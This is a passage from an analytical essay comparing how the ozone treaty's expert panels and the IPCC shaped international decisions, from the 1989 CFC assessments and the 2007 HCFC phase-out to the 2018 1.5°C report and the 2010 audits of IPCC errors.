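Line-by-line approval is the last stage of a long process. The heads of a working group draft the summary while other authors are still writing the chapters. Experts and governments review it alongside the second draft of the report. Governments then send written comments on a revised version before they meet to go through the text. For the synthesis report, the rules allow five to seven working days to approve a summary of 5–10 pages and adopt the longer text. Governments must try to reach consensus. If they cannot reach it, the IPCC explains the differing views and, on request, records them.

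The authors' main protection is that the summary must be consistent with the chapters, and governments have to consult them about whether it is. The National Academies, citing former IPCC chair Robert Watson, argue for a stronger protection, a "veto right" for experts over the scientific content of any report that governments review. Appendix A does not use that phrase. It also lets authors change chapters that governments have already accepted, where necessary to match the approved summary, provided they list the changes in writing. Because only changes that consistency requires are allowed, a government that wanted to reverse a finding would first have to get the authors to accept the reversal in the summary. This limits what a critic could see as a way for governments to edit the science.

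The reason for accepting this burden is legitimacy, because a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. The drawback is that governments with a stake in the climate talks can bargain over the wording before the talks begin, and some have fought hard over particular summaries.

The Montreal Protocol has no equivalent stage. The technology panel forwards its committees' reports to the parties and may attach comments, but it may edit the reports only for style or to correct facts, and only if the committee's heads agree. Governments cannot change the reports. They argue over the text of their own decisions after the experts have finished. The parties set up this division of labour at the start. For the first round of assessments, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they assigned a working group of governments to combine the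 panels' reports and prepare recommendations.

Leaving out government approval probably makes it easier for the experts to be blunt. It also means that a party that dislikes a finding has not already endorsed it. The ozone panels make up for this with other sources of legitimacy, since the parties appoint the technology panel, write its questions and can dismiss its advice without contradicting themselves.

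### Neither body may prescribe policy

The ozone panels have had more direct influence than the IPCC even though they are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The technology panel "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it may not judge the merits of a country's plans or regulations. Its committees must have a balanced membership so that their reports are "policy-neutral". Similarly, IPCC reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", although they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies.

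The technology panel's earlier terms of reference mentioned only technical information. The 2012 version makes one small addition, "recommendations when specifically requested", so the parties can ask the panel to recommend a technical answer, for instance on whether a country's request for an exemption is justified. The 2012 version kept the ban on recommending policy.

The important difference is what the experts compare the options with. Suppose governments ask whether factories could stop using a solvent by 2030, and the experts answer that they could, at a cost of 2 per cent of the price of the finished product. The experts have made no recommendation, and a government could still decide that 2 per cent is too much. But the answer bears so directly on the choice that a recommendation would add little. If governments had asked for a review of everything known about solvents, the same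 fact might have appeared hundreds of pages into the report, and each government would have had to work out the implications itself.

To compare options, the ozone science panel combined the chlorine and bromine from all the controlled chemicals into a single measure of the threat to the ozone layer. It could then draw a curve for each set of controls under discussion, showing when the total would fall below a chosen threshold. According to the National Academies, this was perhaps the panels' most important advance in avoiding political trouble over uncertainty. Governments could see what each proposal would achieve without the scientists having to say which they preferred.

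IPCC reports evaluate options too, and the third working group exists largely to do this. The rules allow it to set out the costs and effects of ways to limit emissions. However, they do not require it to test specific proposals under discussion in the climate talks, and its questions come from an outline that governments agreed years earlier. Both bodies are policy-neutral in the sense that they leave the choice to governments, but the ozone panels more often know which choice governments are about to make.

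### Can experts assess options neutrally?

Philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare policies without favouring some of them. One proposal comes from Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who helped lead the IPCC's work on mitigation for its fifth assessment, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), they compare experts to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The mapmakers should chart several routes, including some to different destinations, and describe what travellers would meet on each, and the navigators choose where to go.

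Edenhofer and Kowarsch argued, following the American philosopher John Dewey, that people cannot sensibly fix their goals before they know what the means involve. They therefore rejected a simpler division of labour, in which politicians choose the goals and experts find the best means. A government might favour a strict limit on warming, for example, until it learns that one way of meeting the limit would use so much land for energy crops that food prices would rise. It might then choose other means, or a different limit. On this view, experts should report the side effects of each pathway as well as its cost, and include pathways that reflect the main competing values. They need not be free of values, but they must make the values behind each pathway visible and avoid leaving out the ones they dislike.

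Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown objected in *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017) that experts cannot hand over all the value judgments in this way. They argue that because scientists can be wrong, they have to decide how much evidence is enough whenever they accept a claim, and that this depends partly on how bad it would be to accept a false claim or reject a true one. Someone who thinks it worse to underestimate the cost of a policy than to overestimate it will demand more evidence for a low estimate. Scientists make such decisions when they choose data, build models and describe uncertainty. Policymakers could not review them all because there are far too many, and researchers made many of them in the original studies, long before any IPCC author began to draw a map.

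I find that objection convincing as a case against perfect neutrality.

It counts less against the idea that some assessments are more neutral than others. Experts can test whether a conclusion changes when they alter a disputed assumption, and report it if it does. Governments can also make some of the value judgments in advance. The parties did this when they told the technology panel to estimate the Multilateral Fund's needs from the cost of compliance and to treat early action separately. Those instructions settled a contentious point about what the money was for, so the panel did not have to. A detailed question leaves fewer such judgments to the experts but cannot remove them all. The panel still had to decide which past projects were a fair guide to future costs.

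Neutrality is also easier when less is at stake. The National Academies note that replacing CFCs mostly affected the industries that used them, so an assessment could succeed by convincing people who worked with the technology. Switching to nuclear power to limit climate change would affect the public far more widely. To compare it with the alternatives, experts would have to weigh risks and costs that fall on different groups, which requires value judgments on which they seldom agree. The early technology assessments for ozone avoided much of this difficulty by leaving costs out. They assumed that rapid innovation would make costs low enough, which assessors of other problems cannot count on.

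### From rules to influence

The request about the Multilateral Fund also illustrates how little we can learn about influence from the rules, since everyone followed the procedure. In July 2026 the technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). IISD reports that the parties then gave the panel further guidance for a supplementary report. In November, after negotiating past midnight, they agreed on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $360 million of this was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years.

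The final sum was little more than half of the panel's lowest figure in July. The parties may have largely ignored the panel, the supplementary report may have justified a lower figure, or donors might have offered even less without the July estimate. The written rules are compatible with all three explanations. They show that the parties asked a precise question and had an answer before they decided, so the panel had an opportunity to influence them. Determining whether it did would require knowing how much the donor governments were prepared to pay before they read the report.

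## Tracing ozone reports into treaty decisions

Documents from earlier ozone negotiations show what some governments had proposed before a report arrived, and where they followed or departed from the experts' figures.

### The failed studies of 1979

Experts tried to assess the alternatives to CFCs long before the technology panel existed. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a US research organization, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences each estimated how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. Rand estimated that the country could cut its use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and the Academy's committee estimated 50 per cent. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, describes both studies in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology.

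Both teams surveyed and interviewed people in industry, and the Academy's committee also included a few industry experts. Opinions varied widely, but both studies supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. People who wanted larger cuts could not rebut this, because most of the relevant knowledge belonged to companies that made or used CFCs. Those companies had little reason to share it, since a firm that lent its best engineers to such a study would lose their time and might bring regulation on itself.

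Some of the pessimism was reasonable, because US regulators had banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978 (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*), and so the large use that was easiest to replace had already ended. Still, ten years later the technology panel judged that the whole world could cut CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. The 1979 studies may have been quite influential in the broad sense, since they strengthened the case for doing nothing.

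The scientific deadlock ended first. Several national assessments had failed to win enough international trust to support a treaty. The 1985 science assessment involved hundreds of scientists from many countries, and the National Academies consider it essential to the 1987 agreement. But other developments also preceded the agreement. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and US industry came to support international controls in 1986. The assessment also dealt mainly with the atmosphere, so governments could not have learned from it how large a cut was practical.

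### What the panels reported in 1989

The technology panel took up that question in its first report, prepared by 110 experts from 22 countries. UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), which combines the findings of all four original panels, gives the technology panel's test of technical feasibility. A cut was feasible if substitutes or other processes could replace the chemical without substantially affecting the properties, performance and reliability of goods and services. A separate economics panel dealt with cost.

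The estimate of 95 per cent by 2000 covered the five CFCs that the treaty already controlled. The panel also reached a judgment on each main use:

| Use of CFCs | What the panel judged feasible |
|---|---|
| Foams (25 per cent of world use) | A cut of 60–70 per cent by 1993 and at least 95 per cent by 1995, depending largely on new HCFCs |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning (25 per cent) | New designs without CFCs already possible in many areas, but up to 15–20 years to replace existing equipment |
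| Solvents for electronics, metal and dry cleaning (16 per cent) | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Aerosol sprays | Replacement with existing options, except in some medical products and minor uses |

Most of the demand for CFCs after 2000 would come from servicing old equipment, especially car air conditioners. The panel expected these uses to disappear within another five to ten years.

It also considered chemicals the 1987 treaty had left out. It judged that the world could stop producing carbon tetrachloride by 2000, except as a raw material for other chemicals, and could cut methyl chloroform, a common cleaning solvent, by at least 90 per cent. The experts disagreed about halons. Most thought conservation and other kinds of fire protection would allow a complete phase-out by 2005. Some thought a cut of 60 per cent within five years was the most industry could manage, and others considered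 any timetable premature until someone found a substitute.

The economics panel said the first 50 per cent cut in CFCs would have little or no net cost, but warned that a phase-out in much less than ten years would cost substantially more, because firms would have to abandon equipment before it wore out.

UNEP also records that more experts reviewed the technology report than wrote it. This seems to conflict with the National Academies' account, in which the panel relied on its members to check one another, though the first round may have been an exception.

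### Comparing options by chlorine level

Governments were considering proposals that covered different chemicals and took effect on different dates. To compare them, scientists could calculate how much chlorine each proposal would leave in the atmosphere much more confidently than how much ozone it would save, because the models of 1989 left out the reactions on ice clouds that cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

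They did this separately for each chemical, one year at a time:

amount next year = amount this year × e^(−1/lifetime) + new emissions

The lifetime is the average number of years the chemical survives in the air. Ten years after emissions stop, about 19 per cent of a chemical with a lifetime of six years remains, compared with about 90 per cent of one with a lifetime of 100 years. The scientists then added up the chlorine atoms from all the chemicals, including a small natural contribution. The total in the late 1980s was about 3 parts per billion. The ozone hole had first appeared when the total was between 1.5 and 2, so 2 parts per billion became the level to return to.

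The synthesis compared five options by the chlorine each would leave in 2050, assuming that every country took part:

| Option | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
| Keep the limits of 1987 | About 8 |
| Phase out CFCs only | About 6 |
| Phase out CFCs and freeze methyl chloroform | About 4.5 |
| Phase out CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | About 3.5 |
| The same, with fewer and less harmful HCFCs as substitutes | Slightly below 3 |

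Robert Watson, who co-chaired the science panel, presented comparisons of this kind to delegates in Nairobi in late summer 1989. The scientists had shown that ending CFCs alone would leave chlorine at twice its existing level, and that an obscure cleaning solvent accounted for much of the difference.

They also tested different phase-out dates. If the world ended all emissions of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and the main HCFC in 1995, chlorine would fall below 2 parts per billion in 2055. Waiting until 2000 would postpone this to 2073, and waiting until 2005 would postpone it to 2091, so each five-year delay would add about 18 years to the life of the ozone hole. Incomplete cuts would matter even more. With a 90 per cent cut in 2000, chlorine would stay above that level until after 2175, and with an 80 per cent cut it would never fall below it. Even after a 95 per cent cut,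 the remaining emissions could determine whether the ozone hole closed before 2100.

In 1989 the scientists still tracked bromine separately from chlorine. They later combined the two in one measure, which weights bromine by how much more ozone each bromine atom destroys than a chlorine atom does.

In these calculations, the estimated lifetimes were uncertain by about 25 per cent, and the scientists assumed that chemicals escaped as soon as factories made them, although CFCs in insulating foam can take more than ten years to leak out. The analysts therefore trusted the differences between options more than the exact dates, and the differences mattered more to negotiators choosing between the options.

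### From Nairobi to London

The panels' figures entered the negotiations almost immediately. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, opened the Nairobi meeting with a proposal to cut CFC consumption by 95 per cent by the end of the century and to end it by 2005. His proposal matches the technology panel's estimate, including the extra years for old equipment, too closely to be a coincidence. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on the meeting, Tolba also proposed phasing out carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform and halving halons by 1995.

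Several governments wanted to phase out CFCs faster than these numbers implied. Many of them cited the Helsinki Declaration of May 1989, which already called for a phase-out by 2000 at the latest. That goal cannot have come from the technology panel's final report, because governments had announced it months before they met to review the report.

Just before the London meeting in June 1990, the European Community wanted to cut CFCs by 50 per cent by 1991–92 and 85 per cent by 1995–96, and to phase them out completely by 1997, or at least before 2000, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament. In London the parties adopted the same three steps, with later deadlines of 1995, 1997 and 2000. The Community accepted this reluctantly, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), and a group of governments declared that they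 would still phase out CFCs by 1997.

The parties followed the technology panel more closely on some chemicals than on others:

| Chemical | Panel's judgment in 1989 | London decision in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs already controlled | Cut of at least 95 per cent by 2000 | Zero from 2000 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Complete phase-out by 2000 | 85 per cent cut by 1995, zero from 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cut of at least 90 per cent by 2000 | 70 per cent cut by 2000, zero from 2005 |
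| Halons | No consensus; most experts favoured 2005 | 50 per cent cut by 1995, zero from 2000 except for essential uses |

The panels probably made the most difference to decisions on carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, which the 1987 treaty did not cover. The chlorine comparison showed why they mattered, and the technology panel found that substitutes already existed for most of their uses. But the parties adopted weaker controls on methyl chloroform than the panel considered feasible. The European Community had sought only a 50 per cent cut by 2000.

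The halon decision is evidence that the parties did not simply follow the panel's experts. They set an earlier date than most of the experts had favoured, choosing the one the European Community had brought to London. They dealt with the experts' doubts by allowing exemptions for essential uses. Evidently, the parties did not need a consensus on feasibility to adopt a strict limit.

The London decision also tests the idea that users ignore reports they consider unfair. In Nairobi some delegations complained that very few experts from developing countries had taken part, with only two on the economics panel. They expressed reservations about that panel's report, and the meeting adopted the synthesis only provisionally. Yet the parties acted within a year. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, and the representatives of India and China, which had not yet joined the treaty, said they would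 recommend the amended text to their governments. Governments may be able to compensate for an unfair assessment process by agreeing on fair terms, and the theory of thresholds does not account for this.

### The faster HCFC phase-out of 2007

The 1989 panel had counted on HCFCs to replace up to 30 per cent of CFCs, although HCFCs also contain chlorine. By the mid-2000s demand for HCFCs was growing quickly in developing countries, and the treaty gave those countries until 2016 to freeze their use and until 2040 to end it.

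At the 2001 meeting of the parties, the European Community proposed asking the technology panel whether an earlier phase-out was possible. Governments considered this premature, according to the campaign group EIA (2007). In 2006, the science panel reported that chlorine would return to its 1980 level 10 to 15 years later than previously thought. In UNEP's *Decision XVIII/12*, the parties noted this "with concern" and asked the technology panel to assess the timing, feasibility and environmental benefits of further measures, with a focus on HCFCs. The science panel's finding seems to have helped persuade governments to formally ask a question they had earlier considered premature.

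The technology panel gave the work to 17 experts, who published TEAP's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007) in August. They first projected that, under the existing limits, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals would stop falling in about 2025 and stay level until 2040, at just over 50,000 tonnes a year weighted by the damage they do to ozone. These emissions would also warm the climate as much as about 900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 3.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at the time. The experts then compared this baseline with several faster schedules.

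They also found that the Kyoto Protocol gave some factory owners in developing countries a perverse incentive to keep making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. Making HCFC-22 produces the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23 as a by-product, and these factories could earn credits for destroying it. The income could be as much as ten times the cost of destroying the gas, and at expected carbon prices it would exceed what the factories earned from selling the refrigerant.

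The benefit of a faster phase-out depended heavily on the baseline. A second briefing by EIA (2007) used World Bank data from the panel's report to project that developing countries would use 24.3 million tonnes of HCFCs between 2005 and 2040 under the existing rules. An earlier phase-out from the same freeze would reduce this to 12.6 million. EIA also examined a stronger option with a freeze in 2008 and complete phase-out by 2025. EIA's projection assumed that demand would nearly triple between 2005 and 2015, whereas the panel preferred a baseline in which demand rose by 78 per cent.

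In September 2007 the parties brought the freeze for developing countries forward to 2013. According to the industry body EFCTC, they also required cuts of 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020, 67.5 per cent by 2025 and 97.5 per cent by 2030. Countries could use the remaining 2.5 per cent to service existing cooling equipment until 2040. The old rules had the same final date but required no cuts before it.

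The panel's August report cannot have prompted the proposals for this decision. The treaty required governments to receive the proposals six months before the meeting, by mid-March, when the task force was still at work. The report could have affected the bargaining that followed. China, for example, named the lack of alternative technologies and economic harm as obstacles to a faster phase-out, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). The task force had examined alternatives, but it had not estimated the cost of the measures, and several developing countries said their support depended on funding.

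Concern about the climate is a rival explanation for the HCFC decision. Earlier in 2007, a team led by Guus Velders had calculated that the Montreal Protocol was cutting greenhouse gases by several times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. Andersen and colleagues call the team's paper "the motivation" for the decision in one passage and only one of several contributing factors in another. They also argue that the old schedule would have protected the ozone layer anyway. IGSD's *Strengthened Ozone Treaty Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* (2007) describes the advocacy group's year-long campaign to tell governments about the climate benefits. A week after the decision, President George W. Bush praised it because it would "dramatically reduce greenhouse gas emissions", in remarks that appear in EPA's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*.

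However, the rival explanation also involves the panels, because Stephen Andersen, who co-chaired the technology panel, helped organize the Velders paper. He had first tried to get its argument into the science panel's 2006 report, but that panel needed a peer-reviewed estimate and none existed. If the Bulletin's summary is accurate, he also told governments at the September meeting that the technology panel recommended a faster phase-out, which would seem to violate the panel's ban on recommending policy.

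Governments probably acted in 2007 more because of the climate argument than because of the August report. The report more likely helped them choose the intermediate steps. In UNEP's *Decision XIX/8*, the parties thanked the panel for its analysis, but they might have done so even if it had changed no one's mind.

### Why companies shared what they knew

Between 1979 and 1989, experts from industry went from reinforcing the case against cuts to showing how to make them. Parson attributes the technology panel's success to three conditions:

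- The problems were hard enough that companies gained from working on them together, and focused enough that organizers could tell which experts they needed.
- The experts knew enough about one another's work to spot a false claim, and their commercial interests differed enough to make them challenge it.
- Participants stood to gain from the work, but not so much from any particular finding that they spent their time manoeuvring for advantage.

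The most important private gain was help in complying with the law. The panel began work soon after governments agreed to halve CFCs. In countries such as the United States, which had already given up most CFC sprays, companies had to make the cuts in refrigerators, foams and solvents, where CFCs were harder to replace. The panel's working groups gave them access to more expertise than even the largest firm had, and protection from antitrust law. Participants also learned which markets were about to grow, and won the respect of leading engineers at rival firms.

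Most of the panel's early members came from companies that used CFCs. Negotiators distrusted CFC producers, which had obstructed regulation for years, and the panel excluded the producers' experts until 1990. Companies that only used CFCs could be fairly indifferent to which chemical they used, as long as it worked.

Parson supports this explanation by comparing different activities of the panel. When participants believed they could block further controls, few serious experts took part and the reports were technically weak. When a finding might determine whether particular companies succeeded or failed, participants withheld information. These contrasts are better evidence than a single success, although the article does not name the cases. The explanation can be examined more closely in the case of methyl bromide, a pesticide that the same panel assessed for the same parties.

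Parson's account explains why experts with valuable private knowledge would contribute to a report, which is missing from the theory of salience, credibility and legitimacy because that theory is mostly about how users judge a report. His account also implies that companies will not tell governments what is feasible until regulation is in force or clearly on its way, though governments might prefer to know before they regulate. In 1987 governments had to agree on the first cut without a good assessment of the substitutes.

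### How an assessment changes what is feasible

Estimating the amount of chlorine in the air does not alter it. Estimating how quickly industry can replace a chemical may speed up the replacement, because the people making the estimate also work on the problem. In the ozone treaty this produced a cycle:

1. Governments set a limit, and companies that must meet it send experts to the panel.
2. The experts compare what they have tried and find ways to go beyond the limit.
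3. They take these ideas back to their companies and industries, which start using them.
4. The panel reports that larger cuts are feasible, and governments tighten the limit.

Halons are a good example. One co-chair of the panel's halon committee was responsible for the US Air Force's halon phase-out, and the other chaired the US National Fire Protection Association committee that set standards for halon use. Andersen and colleagues report that the two organized the research and demonstrations needed to stop people releasing halon in tests and training, which had caused 90 per cent of emissions. Members of the solvents committee showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. Andersen and colleagues are former insiders with reason to emphasize the panel's part, but the panel's published estimates did change quickly. In 1989 its experts could not agree on any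 timetable for halons. By November 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), they thought developed countries could feasibly phase out both CFCs and halons by 1997 or earlier, and methyl chloroform as early as 1995.

The parties had asked for the earliest feasible date for phasing out methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen in 1992, they set developed countries' phase-out dates at 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

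This cycle makes it hard to judge how accurate the panel was. Parson notes that its estimates usually proved correct or slightly cautious. But governments adopted limits partly because of those estimates, and the limits gave companies a reason to make the estimates come true. The low estimates of 1979 may also have been self-fulfilling, because without limits on CFCs there was little market for substitutes and companies had less reason to develop them.

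The new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and some delegations in Nairobi pointed out that nobody could sell them profitably unless governments discouraged or banned CFCs. When the panel said that a phase-out by 2000 was feasible, it was therefore partly predicting what the governments reading its report would do.

### Sequence and cause

Companies sometimes acted before both the panel and the treaty. In 1988 AT&T, Nortel and Seiko Epson began pledging to stop cleaning electronics with CFCs, and armed forces were also looking for substitutes. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues describe leading companies making large cuts before the treaty took effect in January 1989.

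Progress in industry may therefore have made both the panel optimistic and governments willing to regulate. Causation may also have run the other way, with companies moving early because they expected a stricter limit. The panel's contribution is even harder to isolate because some of the engineers who developed the substitutes also sat on it.

Specific details reveal more about the panels' influence than the order of events does. Tolba's proposal for a 95 per cent cut shows that a panel's figure reached the negotiations, while in the halon decision governments went beyond what the experts could agree on. But UNEP's record of the London meeting lists what many delegations wanted without showing whether their ministers had relied on the panels, their own scientists or assurances from companies at home.

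## Tracing IPCC reports into climate negotiations

Climate negotiators have left a fuller record of how they used expert reports than the ozone negotiators did in London. They have argued in public over how to respond to particular IPCC reports, and some of their decisions repeat IPCC figures or require countries to use IPCC methods.

### The first assessment and the 1992 convention

In 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the IPCC for advice that included "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate" (Hughes, *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*). The first assessment followed in 1990, and governments used it to negotiate the convention.

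The scientists had calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its concentration of the time would require immediately cutting emissions from human activity by more than 60 per cent. In the 1992 convention, governments set an objective of stabilizing greenhouse gas concentrations but did not say at what level. They asked industrialized countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The assessment therefore helped governments decide to have a treaty, but had little visible effect on how much they agreed to cut emissions.

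The ozone science assessment of 1985 had a similar effect. But the ozone treaty gave its parties a schedule that they could tighten, by a vote if necessary. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide nearly everything by consensus, and a few governments can block a text that everyone else supports.

### The 1.5°C report

In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Keating notes in *Q&A* (2026) that some observers credit the IPCC's fifth assessment with informing this goal. However, the lower figure owed a lot to years of pressure from small island states, and scientists had published little about 1.5°C by then. The parties therefore invited the IPCC to prepare a special report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emission paths that would limit warming to that level.

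The report should have been highly salient. The treaty's own parties had asked for it, and they had chosen a year in which they also planned to take stock of their collective efforts. The IPCC delivered it on time, and governments approved its summary line by line in South Korea in October 2018, two months before the annual climate conference in Katowice, Poland. It compared two levels of warming, much as the ozone scientists had compared packages of controls:

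| | Limiting warming to 1.5°C | Limiting warming to 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | About 45 per cent lower | About 25 per cent lower |
| Year when net emissions reach zero | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |
| Decline of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90 per cent | More than 99 per cent |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one in a century | At least one in a decade |

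In Katowice most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. US delegates said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it, which their government had not done. Without a consensus, the convention's committee on scientific advice dropped the passage. The conference later welcomed the report's "timely completion", thanked the scientists, and invited countries to use the information. In June 2019 the parties closed the discussion without endorsing any of the report's findings.

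A formal request therefore did not ensure that governments would use the answer, partly because no particular decision depended on it. When the ozone parties ask how much money the Multilateral Fund needs, they have to agree on a sum at their next meeting whether or not they like the estimate. The Katowice conference, by contrast, had no common emission limit to revise, because each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement.

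The episode also weakens the argument that approving a summary commits governments to it. All four could have blocked the summary in October but let it through. Two months later they treated that approval as only a judgment that the report was ready to publish.

The main figures eventually reached a treaty text. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties recognized that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, relative to 2010, and to net zero around the middle of the century. These figures match the 2018 report too closely to have come from anywhere else. In the first global stocktake, in 2023, the parties replaced them with newer ones from the sixth assessment, which were cuts in all greenhouse gases of 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, relative to 2019. At least these sentences would have read differently without the IPCC. But the parties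 only recognized what their goal would require, and no country took on an obligation to make the cuts. The change between Katowice and Glasgow also had a simpler cause, which was the election of a new president in the United States.

The report seems to have had a more direct effect in Britain. A week after its release, the government asked its statutory climate advisers whether to strengthen the 2050 target, then an 80 per cent cut in emissions. The advisers recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. British law already allowed ministers to change the target if climate science had developed significantly, provided they consulted the advisers first. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, and here too ministers with other motives would have had to cite new science. Large climate protests that spring may also have influenced the decision. Still,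 the report was much easier to use where the law gave someone the power to act on it.

### Removing figures in Berlin

Governments can also weaken a report before it reaches negotiators. In April 2014 they met in Berlin to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's volume on mitigation. Figures in the draft grouped countries by World Bank income category. They showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions. They also showed how heavily richer countries relied on goods whose manufacture had caused emissions elsewhere.

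Several developing countries objected to figures that grouped countries differently from the 1992 convention, which divides the world into industrialized countries, with heavier obligations, and everyone else. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and a chart in an approved summary could have been used to argue for dividing obligations differently too. Because the session needed consensus, the figures were removed from the summary, but they remained in the longer technical summary and the chapters.

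Some of the scientists protested. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote an open letter to the organizers about a separate part of the summary, the section on the same subject. A small group of delegates had cut it by nearly three-quarters, removing whatever any government found uncomfortable. Stavins did not accuse the delegates of bad faith. Their jobs included protecting their countries' positions in the climate talks, where several of them would also be negotiators.

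Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought the delegates had a point about the groupings. They argued in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that there is no neutral way to sort countries. A chart of recent growth by income group draws attention to China, while a chart of emissions since 1850, or of emissions per person, draws attention to Europe and the United States. Experts who want to present several routes without favouring one, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend, could have shown all of these charts. The organizers had thought about neutrality, since Edenhofer himself co-chaired the Berlin session, but even a fair set of charts would have needed the consent of every government that disliked one of them.

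Governments fought over these figures, which suggests they thought people used IPCC summaries. The effect of deleting the figures is harder to identify. The data remained public, and in Paris the following year governments largely abandoned the old division anyway, requiring every country to submit a target. The deletion mattered more for people who read only the summary.

Until the mid-1990s, industry and environmental groups could speak during the IPCC's line-by-line approval sessions. According to Hughes, the IPCC restricted this after a 1995 session at which observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, a US industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that appeared to delay progress.

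### Guidelines for counting emissions

At the same Katowice conference that would not welcome the 1.5°C report, the parties to the Paris Agreement decided that every party "shall use" the IPCC's 2006 guidelines to calculate its national greenhouse gas inventory, the official record of what a country emits and absorbs. The Kyoto Protocol had already required industrialized countries to use methods that the IPCC had accepted.

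Most of the calculations start from a simple formula:

emissions = amount of an activity × emissions per unit of that activity

For example, burning petrol that contains one terajoule of energy releases about 69 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country whose cars burn 1,000 terajoules of petrol reports about 69,000 tonnes. The guidelines supply standard values like this for sources from cement kilns to cattle, for use by countries without their own measurements. For the sources that matter most, countries should use national data or detailed models if they can. Each country's choice of method therefore depends partly on its resources, but reviewers can see how it reached its total.

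Governments also need a conversion rate to add emissions of different gases together. In Katowice they adopted the rate from the fifth assessment that compares warming over 100 years, which counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The assessment's figure over 20 years is 84. A country with many cattle would have a much higher emissions total with the 20-year figure, so the choice involves a value judgment. The IPCC published both figures, and governments chose between them.

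The guidelines affect what governments do as directly as any ozone report. Officials look up a number in them and enter it in a document that the treaty requires. Governments had good reasons to accept the guidelines. They had already agreed to report their emissions and needed a common method to compare the results. Using the method also does not commit anyone to emit less, so a country that objects to cutting its emissions can still want its rivals to count theirs properly.

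The ozone technology panel's reports on feasible phase-out dates were more ambitious than the IPCC's guidelines because they were relevant to how strict the limits should be. The guidelines are therefore good evidence that the IPCC can produce work its users apply directly, but weaker evidence that it could settle a dispute over who must cut emissions and by how much.

Technical guidance also becomes political when it determines who gets credit. The IPCC is preparing a methodology report on removing carbon dioxide from the air and on capturing and storing it. According to IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*, governments reached a compromise on its outline in October 2025. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* adds that the deal included a 2026 expert meeting to look further at ocean-based removal methods.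 A country that could count such removals would report lower net emissions, so the decision to include them in the guidelines or leave them out has commercial and diplomatic consequences.

### The audits of 2010

In January 2010 the news media reported two errors in the impacts volume of the IPCC's 2007 assessment. One was a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. IPCC authors had taken it from a campaign group's report, and it had no sound scientific basis. The other was a statement that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26 per cent, with another 29 per cent at risk of flooding from rivers.

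The Dutch parliament debated the IPCC's reliability that month, and the environment minister asked PBL, the government's environmental assessment agency, to investigate. PBL had some stake in the outcome, since it had supplied the wrong figure for the Netherlands. Its staff checked the eight chapters on regional impacts, where both errors had appeared. They traced conclusions in the summaries back through the chapters to the original sources, as Strengers, Meyer and colleagues (2013) describe in *Opening up scientific assessments for policy*.

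They separated clear mistakes from weaknesses in the way the authors had supported a statement:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate statements that a simple correction could fix | 5 |
| Inaccurate statements that required a new assessment of the issue | 2 |
| References to the wrong source, or incorrect citations | 3 |
| Expert judgments whose reasoning a reader could not follow | 10 |
| Other weaknesses, such as untraceable references and unsupported generalizations | 11 |

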